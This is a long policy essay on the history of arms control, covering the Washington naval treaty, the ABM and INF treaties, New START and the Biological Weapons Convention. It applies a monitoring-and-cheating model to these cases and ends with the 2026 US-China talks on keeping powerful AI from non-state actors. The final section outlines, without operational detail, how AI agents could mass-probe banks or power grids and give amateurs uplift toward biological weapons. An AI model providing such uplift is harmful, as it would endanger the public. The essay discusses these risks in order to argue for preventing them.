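| V | B's expected value if A catches it and the deal collapses | 4 |
| S | What the deal saves the two sides together, compared with having no deal | 3 |

With δ at 0.95, the disputed prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 over all rounds. Suppose an arms race would leave A with 13 and B with 4, and waste the other 3, which is S. A can offer B up to all of S as a reward for complying and still do no worse than in the race.

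A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)**

The left side is what B risks by cheating for one round. B loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because A then sees it (probability λ), or if the arming fails and A's spies notice the attempt (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is what B hopes to gain, which is the chance of becoming newly armed times the advantage of being armed over being caught, minus the cost of trying.

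In the example, W − V is 10, so the right side is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.75. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 3, which equals 0.285 + 2.565τ.

| Chance of detection (τ) | Risk from cheating | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.41 | 0.75 | B would cheat, so there is no deal |
| About 18 per cent | 0.75 | 0.75 | Turning point |
| 60 per cent | 1.82 | 0.75 | The deal holds |

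An 18 per cent chance of detecting cheating in each round is enough because arming usually takes many rounds. At that rate, A would have about a 62 per cent chance of catching a persistent cheat before it succeeded.

The required level of detection rises quickly when a weapon takes less time to build. If λ alone doubles to 0.2, the required level rises from about 18 per cent to about 50 per cent. It also rises with W − V. A hidden bomb matters more to a rival that has none than to one that has a hundred, so Coe and Vaynman reason that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred.

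### The transparency-security trade-off

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, B can raise τ by opening its territory to inspectors. But a team that checks a base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base, and perhaps how weak the rest of the army is. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that monitoring good enough to show compliance may also expose military weaknesses.

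Extending the example shows how this can make a deal impossible. Suppose the inspectors' findings would raise A's expected value from a conflict from 13 to 16. A will now keep to the deal only if it can expect at least 16 from the next round on, which is worth 0.95 × 16 = 15.2 today. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth −0.2 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4) = 4.55. With 1 added for the current round, the deal would have to provide 20.75 to keep both sides in, but there is only 20 to share. If the inspections had raised A's value only to 14, the total would have been 18.85, and a deal would have been possible.

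In the model, the rivals can agree without inspectors if a state's own intelligence is good enough. Otherwise they need inspectors, and can agree only if the necessary inspections would not reveal too much else. Without this trade-off, the model would always allow some deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could make itself transparent.

Limits on capital ships could be verified without inspection because the ships were enormous, took years to build and stood in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or judging the size of their guns. A French delegate said it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered that tolerable because it expected to notice a large one.

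The Admiralty was too confident about guns, whose size was evidently easier to hide than a ship's existence. After the limits expired, Japan built the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships in the world, in great secrecy. American intelligence established only after the war that their guns measured 18.1 inches rather than 16.

### Why wider disarmament failed

Aircraft and armies were much harder to limit. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up large numbers of trained men at short notice. In the model's terms, λ was high and τ was low. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could distinguish the civilian industry from the military one. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons. AI models present the same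 problem because they serve both civilian and military users.

An agreement on aircraft or armies would therefore have needed inspectors. The victors had already imposed inspection on Germany through the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain and France believed it had worked. Inspection in Germany was probably strict, but it may not have been sufficient, since Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s, out of the inspectors' reach.

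France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would stay weaker. Britain refused to accept them on its territory. The Admiralty warned in a 1932 memorandum that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. In 1933 the head of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked it, and British ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise.

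The Americans similarly worried that inspections might let the Japanese learn too much about the defences of the Philippines, which Article XIX had prevented the United States from improving.

These records are good evidence that the trade-off influenced governments, but the British case fits the model less exactly than it first appears. In the model, B fears that the state inspecting it will exploit what it learns. France, however, had no plan to attack Britain. London feared that an ally would lose confidence in it, and presumably that Germany would find out as well.

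Agreement on inspection also probably would not have saved the general disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. Germany demanded military equality, France would not concede it without stronger guarantees, and Adolf Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933. The trade-off probably explains why Britain and France could not agree on a plan, but any plan would still have needed German consent.

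### How the limits came apart

Competition soon moved to cruisers, which navies built up to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Japan's cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than the American ones, and its navy meant them to substitute for battleships. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain and the United States could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, traces the rivalry between the two through these years, although neither was the other's likely enemy.

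At London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the Washington treaty had not capped. France and Italy did not accept these limits. All five powers agreed to start no replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936, though France and Italy kept the right to build those they had postponed.

Some governments also broke the limits on individual ships. Italy began two battleships in 1934 and declared them at 35,000 tons, but they were about 5,000 tons heavier. Several of its cruisers were also overweight. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy, Italy's oversized battleships encouraged France to exceed the limits too. The Admiralty had expected to miss this sort of cheating, which did not destroy the treaty.

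Japan ended the treaty by openly withdrawing from it. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, Katō Kanji, a senior officer, was heard to shout that "war with America starts now". The London limits on cruisers angered them further, and after the army seized Manchuria in 1931, the politicians who favoured cooperation with Britain and America lost ground. Takahashi, by then finance minister, kept resisting the armed forces' budgets until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

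On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Its ambassador said that Japan could no longer accept the ratio system, and that it had asked the other powers to give notice jointly but none would (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Secretary of State Hull immediately acknowledged that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty" and that disarmament had to rest on voluntary agreements (Hull, 1934, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*).

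No one could compel Japan to stay. It had announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria, and the United States had never joined. The remaining remedy was reciprocity, in this case building more ships. Britain and the United States were confident that they could win such a race. When Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, the *Los Angeles Times* declared, "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

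Reciprocity failed to deter Japan partly because the threat came too late. The United States had not even built up to its treaty limits for most of this period, so Japanese naval leaders could hope to get ahead before it responded. As a rough illustration using the model, if B comes to expect 6.5 from an arms race instead of 4, while A still expects 13, the deal saves only 0.5 and fails even if A detects cheating 60 per cent of the time. Better monitoring could not have kept Japan in a treaty when its navy preferred an arms race.

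Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of individual ships and provided for exchanges of information on construction, but it did not cap total tonnage. Japan and Italy did not join them in signing, which Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, regretted in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936). Italy was angry about the League's sanctions over its invasion of Ethiopia. Britain had meanwhile made its own naval agreement with Germany in 1935, which set aside the naval limits of Versailles. The limits on the great powers themselves and those on defeated Germany thus broke down within a few years of each other.

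### Whether the treaty worked

The case for the treaty rests on the long pause in battleship building that followed it. After Britain began its two permitted battleships in 1922, none of the three largest navies started another until 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, when Britain laid the keels of two. That timing is hard to reconcile with Costlow's view that the treaty only confirmed what governments wanted anyway. Coe and Vaynman accept that the interwar conferences prevented neither an arms race nor another world war, but credit them with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade. President Herbert Hoover estimated that naval limits saved the United States $1 billion, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

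Costlow argues that competition merely shifted. The naval race continued, although Hughes had said the treaty "absolutely ends" it. Besides cruisers, navies put more effort into submarines, destroyers and aircraft carriers. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, had begun as capital ships that the treaty cancelled.

The treaty shifted competition to cruisers, but the new race was smaller than the old one. The United States built 18 heavy cruisers under the treaties, totaling about 180,000 tons. The capital ships it gave up in 1922 would have totaled about three times that, and Japan and Britain would have felt pressed to respond. Tonnage is a crude measure here because it leaves out light cruisers and barely reflects the value of carriers, which grew enormously. Still, the treaty seems to have done more than move the race,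 since it removed the most expensive part.

Costlow's more serious charge is that the treaty helped bring on war. American and British politicians kept expecting further limits, so they postponed rearmament, and by 1941 Japan saw a chance to strike before the American fleet outgrew its own. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 made this argument about time running out. But the treaty allowed the United States a larger fleet than Congress chose to pay for. And if governments had already decided to cut their navies, as Costlow also maintains, the treaty cannot be mainly to blame for the weakness that followed. The stronger criticism is that Britain and the United States were slow to rearm after 1934, when they had two years' warning that the limits would end.

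The treaty is better evidence than the Syria or Iran cases that great powers could accept limits on their own AI, because its members gave up warships they were already building. It also had conditions that an AI agreement might lack. Three governments wanted to save money at the same time, rivals could count warships from outside the shipyards, and a violation took years to matter. Even under these conditions, the treaty lasted only as long as its least satisfied member thought it was worth keeping.

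## Arms limits between Washington and Moscow, 1972 to 2026

Washington and Moscow limited their own nuclear forces under a series of treaties that began in 1972, the last of which expired in February 2026. They did so even though no outside authority could make either of them comply. The only real penalty behind the agreements was reciprocity, which had come too late to keep Japan in the naval treaties.

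| Treaty | In force | What both sides gave up | Monitoring | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Nationwide defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Intelligence, with inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew over a Russian violation |
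| New START | 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear forces above fixed caps | Intelligence and data exchanges, with inspections until 2020 | Expired |

### The ABM Treaty and the radar at Krasnoyarsk

Missile defences can feed an arms race because a rival can overcome them by building more missiles. In a secret letter in January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries could incur "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the talks that produced the ABM Treaty to this letter.

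Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota to protect missile silos and shut it in 1976, after a few months of full operation. Neither country had to scrap a large existing system, so they gave up less hardware than the naval powers did in 1922. But each government agreed to leave most of its people exposed to the other's missiles.

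The 1972 agreements did not require either side to admit inspectors. Talks on a freeze of nuclear forces had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the later talks succeeded because satellites had by then made cheating much easier to detect. The ABM Treaty protected satellite monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. It also set up a joint commission where the two governments could raise complaints in private.

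Large radars take years to build, longer than any other part of a missile defence, so the treaty restricted where they could go. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

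In January 1984, President Ronald Reagan's administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but it neither left the treaty nor built a forbidden radar of its own. In 1988 it said it would conclude no new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had violated the treaty. It never went into operation. The Americans could safely spend six years arguing because one unfinished radar did not give the Soviet Union a national defence.

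The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by withdrawing from it. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against the few missiles that a country such as North Korea might launch. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, and Russia renounced START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

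Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the record contradicts Johnson's reasoning. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its warheads after the 1972 treaty limited American defences, but in 2002 Russia signed a treaty to reduce warheads weeks before the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty took effect. The first point is fair, though the United States also expanded its warheads. A companion agreement of 1972 had frozen the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, and both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. The second point looks weaker now, because in 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the weapons were real. Russia was poor in 2002 and may have had to delay its response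 until it could afford new weapons.

### The missiles that both sides destroyed

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded from 1983 by basing American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides reduce such missiles to zero. According to Perkovich, Richard Perle, the official who persuaded him, wanted to win support in Congress for new weapons by appearing to pursue arms control. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev surprised the Americans by accepting.

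By the middle of 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow gave up more missiles, but in return Washington gave up the Pershing IIs, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

Satellites were not enough to monitor this treaty because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors see things such as stealth technology and radar. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

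The final treaty let inspectors visit listed sites at short notice, watch the destruction of missiles and keep a permanent post outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, also made a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Americans installed a sensor at the gate that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted one, a practical way to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

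The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. From about 2008 Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, these tests let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

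By 2011, American officials suspected that a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed and later said that its range was just under the limit. It also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The Trump administration began research on an American missile, imposed trade restrictions on the Russian manufacturers, and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. On 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres.

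The American response did not make Russia give up the 9M729 missile, and perhaps Russia did not mind losing the INF Treaty. Putin had complained in 2007 that it bound Russia while neighbouring countries freely built the missiles it banned. Perkovich thinks that cheating often indicates that an old bargain has come to favour one party, and that the parties may then need to adjust it. Washington had a second reason to leave, which was that the treaty had never applied to China, and China had built a large force of the missiles that the United States could not have. In 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and in August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy them.

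### When adversaries agree

The INF Treaty is the leading case in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a study of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. Vaynman asks why adversaries sometimes sign such agreements and why only some include serious monitoring. Her proposed answer is uncertainty about the other side, particularly when its domestic politics are changing.

On 10 September 1987 Reagan met his senior officials in a Miami hotel room to settle how much verification the treaty needed. The officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman argues that these doubts probably helped the treaty, because each government had reason to think its old view of the other might be out of date.

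She describes two paths to an agreement. In hedging, states that used to trust each other's informal restraint become less sure of it, so they write an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of data. In risking, a state that had expected its rival to cheat begins to think the rival might comply, and takes a chance on an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two paths lead to different treaties. Suppose a state gains 4 from informal restraint if its rival also holds back, and loses 8 if the rival secretly arms. Light monitoring exposes some secrets but catches some cheating, so the outcomes become 3 and −3. Intensive monitoring exposes more secrets but catches most cheating early, so they become 1.5 and −0.5. Without restraint, the state gets 0. The table gives the average outcome for different estimates of how likely the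 rival is to cheat.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | Informal restraint |
| 30 per cent | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Agreement with light monitoring |
| 60 per cent | −3.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | Agreement with intensive monitoring |
| 90 per cent | −6.8 | −2.4 | −0.3 | No restraint |

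Hedging is the move from 10 to 30 per cent, and risking is the move from 90 to 60. In both cases the state still thinks its old view is probably right, but it is no longer sure enough to act on that view alone.

The INF Treaty is imperfect evidence for this, because a rival that moves from 90 to 60 per cent has become more promising as well as less predictable. The treaty may have come from better expectations of Gorbachev, with the uncertainty incidental. Hedging is a better test of the theory, because the two states write an agreement even though the rival looks worse than before. Coe and Vaynman's earlier account also stresses a change of view in Moscow, where the political leadership decided that the Soviet military had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that letting Americans in would do little harm to Soviet power.

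### New START without its inspectors

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers (long-range missiles and heavy bombers). It also limited each country to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, which made it harder to expand quickly. When the treaty took effect, the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads and 882 deployed launchers, so it had to make most of the cuts. Russia was already under both caps, with 1,537 warheads and 521 launchers, so it mainly gave up the chance to build back up.

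Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Each side could therefore make up to 18 inspections a year, in which the hosts opened selected missiles and inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and sent each other thousands of notices about movements and tests.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and wanted future talks to cover British and French weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In March a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information on its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov reported in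 *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023). Russia soon added that it would still give notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

The United States responded in kind by withholding its own data and notices and cancelling the visas of Russian inspectors, but it kept to the caps and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned. Russia did not return, though it apparently stayed close to the caps. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but reported that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. American analysts made this judgement without any inspections.

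The numerical limits roughly held for three years after the monitoring collapsed. One likely reason is that both countries could add warheads to missiles and bombers they already had. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many they could add.

| Force | United States could add | Russia could add |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds |
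| Submarines | 400 to 500 warheads, over many months | 200 to 300 warheads |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads, some of them only after several years | About 400 warheads |

At most, both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals. A country that broke out of the treaty could expect its rival to follow before the extra warheads gave it much advantage. Fear of this response may not fully explain why both countries kept to the caps, because they had planned their modernisation around them, and the American programme was already late and short of staff.

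### Ten months without limits

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not answer before the treaty expired. On 5 February 2026, hours after it did, he called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a new and better one, according to DW (2026).

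Washington and Moscow have not started negotiating new arms limits. A source told Kommersant that by August the Russian government saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

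According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is preparing guidance that gives more weight to tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars. The guidance may give less weight to destroying an enemy's long-range weapons before they can strike, a mission that has long driven demand for more warheads. This could avoid a race in the long-range weapons that New START covered but encourage one in tactical weapons, which the treaty never limited.

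On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that the Chinese would stop building weapons if he cut 2,000 American ones, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. But Xi Jinping's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. That omission may be a small opening. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

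### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but none of the three sponsors could check whether the others complied. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stock, which his advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal.

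The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where all three sponsors have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines, as a cover for much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Washington asked about the outbreak the next year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

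Satellite photographs of the Soviet plants could not show what was growing in the tanks. The first detailed evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed. Perkovich still lists the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that Russia has not fully obeyed.

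Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too, and changed his mind only after visiting their old facilities in 1991.

Even after the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons program came to light, the United States could not credibly threaten to resume making such weapons in return, because it had abandoned its own program when it no longer wanted them. London and Washington instead pressed Moscow privately.

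### Enforcement by reciprocity

When reciprocity works, a country can respond to a breach of missile limits by exceeding them too, without a vote in the Security Council. The threat to do so is believable when the country would want the extra missiles in an unrestrained arms race, because carrying it out then serves its own defence. Sanctions on Iran, by contrast, burdened the governments that imposed them.

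Threatening to end a treaty deters cheating only if the cheater fears the arms race that would follow. In 1989 the Soviet Union wanted a new treaty more than it wanted its radar. Russia in 2019 probably cared more about its new missile than about keeping the INF Treaty, so the threat to end that treaty had little effect. The injured country also has to detect the cheating in time and be able to catch up. A limit on AI would meet this last condition only if a developer that had stopped could restart soon enough to close the gap.

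Reciprocity is blunt because it usually means withdrawal, which "scuttles the agreement as a whole" (Egel and Vaynman, 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). If Russia did exceed the New START limit by a few warheads in 2024, US withdrawal would have freed it to add hundreds. Withdrawal can also hurt allies. Russia's 9M729 missile threatens European cities and bases far more than American ones, yet Washington decided to end the INF Treaty, which banned it.

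Governments have also responded to violations in milder ways. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty because of the Krasnoyarsk radar, began research that the existing treaty allowed in response to the 9M729 missile, and stopped sharing data after Russia did while staying within the caps. Only the first response got a violator to comply, and that took six years and a change of leadership in Moscow.

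### Whether democracies overlook cheating

Sceptics of arms control doubt that a democracy will use even these responses. Dodge argues that elected leaders become attached to the agreements they inherit or sign. Governments dislike telling voters they have become less safe, so officials play down violations and treat those who complain as alarmists. Authoritarian governments face no such pressure and break limits when it suits them. In a foreword, Keith Payne adds that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process. Dodge concludes that the United States is probably more secure without treaties, given how Washington has practised arms control.

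The delay over the 9M729 missile supports this view. American officials waited about three years to make their suspicions of a violation public, and the United States took another five to leave the INF Treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar case does not support it, since the Reagan administration announced that violation within months. Nor has the United States been especially reluctant to leave agreements. Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on them and the United States to withdraw, including from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal while the other side was complying. That record makes it hard to describe the problem as democracies keeping their word while dictatorships break theirs.

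Egel and Vaynman reply to the sceptics that a violated agreement can still be worth keeping. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory with cameras. Russia had been violating parts of it since at least 2010, but the flights still gave the United States pictures of Russian activity around Ukraine in 2014 that it could show to others without exposing its spies. They also note that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk dispute was unresolved.

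The paper overstates one example when it says that Soviet violations did not lead to the collapse of SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons that the United States observed without ratifying. Reagan cited those violations in May 1986 when he announced that the United States would no longer keep to the treaty's limits, and American forces exceeded them that November. The episode still fits the paper's broader claim that cheating need not prevent later agreements, because Reagan signed the INF Treaty the following year.

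The harm from an overlooked violation depends on the weapon. An unfinished radar did little harm, and a few extra warheads would have changed little between countries with more than 1,500 each. The secret biological programme was far more serious and is the sceptics' strongest case, although the main problem there was that nobody could prove the violation.

The two camps propose similar remedies. Dodge wants Congress to make each administration list a treaty's likely violations in advance, with concrete consequences for each one. Egel and Vaynman want treaties to contain penalties short of withdrawal, and cite the snapback of sanctions on Iran as a model. Between Washington and Moscow, though, one side would still have to be able to impose any such penalty alone.

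## The United States and China in 2026: keeping powerful AI from outsiders

The United States and China have no agreement that limits the AI either may build. Their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and the first proposal in the talks on AI was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups. These outsiders differ from Syria and Iran because nobody can negotiate with them as a group or cut off their oil exports.

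### Three summits and an alert channel

The two governments had held one earlier official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but it produced no result. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw that dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations, while Washington treated it as a matter of national security. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

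The subject became more urgent on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point for reviving the talks. After Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

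Officials discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and Xi said it should stay "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The leaders set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel to alert each other to incidents. The American documents use the term "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes AI sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

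Both governments confirmed the channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). This is close to what Bessent described in May, although "misuse" could also cover governments' conduct.

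On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these topics. A week later neither government had said who would staff the alert channel, what counted as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

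Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump then told NBC that they had agreed some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

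Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two phrases differ in scope, since a drone that picks out a single truck would fall under the first but perhaps not the second. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

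| Item | Whom it would bind | What the two countries give up |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors (May) | Private groups, and the AI companies that would have to keep models from them | Nothing so far; some freedom to release models if it takes effect |
| Incident alert channel (September) | Both governments | Some secrecy about their own accidents |
| Exchange on testing before release (November) | Nobody | Some technical knowledge |
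| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Both armed forces | Possibly some speed in combat |
| Minimum guardrails (November) | Undefined | Undefined |

Only the military understanding is clearly mutual restraint, and it may require either country to give up very little. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 each country kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons because it thought this wise, not because the other did. The two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

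The November understanding seems to reach beyond nuclear weapons. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, had predicted before the May summit that the two countries would not give up the military advantages of AI in any other field. His prediction may still prove correct in practice, because an officer who approves a long list of targets drawn up by a machine counts as "involved".

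### Why both might want denial

Kyle Chan argues for joint action in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of Brookings essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run the dialogue since 2019. Chan's main concern is "malicious uplift", the harm that AI lets people do beyond what their own skills would allow.

In a cyberattack, hundreds or thousands of AI agents could simultaneously search a bank or power company for weaknesses and write code to exploit each one they find. AI could also help an amateur obtain materials for a biological weapon, follow laboratory procedures and plan how to spread a pathogen, while specialised design tools could help make the pathogen more contagious or lethal. Neither government would want a private group to have these abilities, whichever country it meant to attack first.

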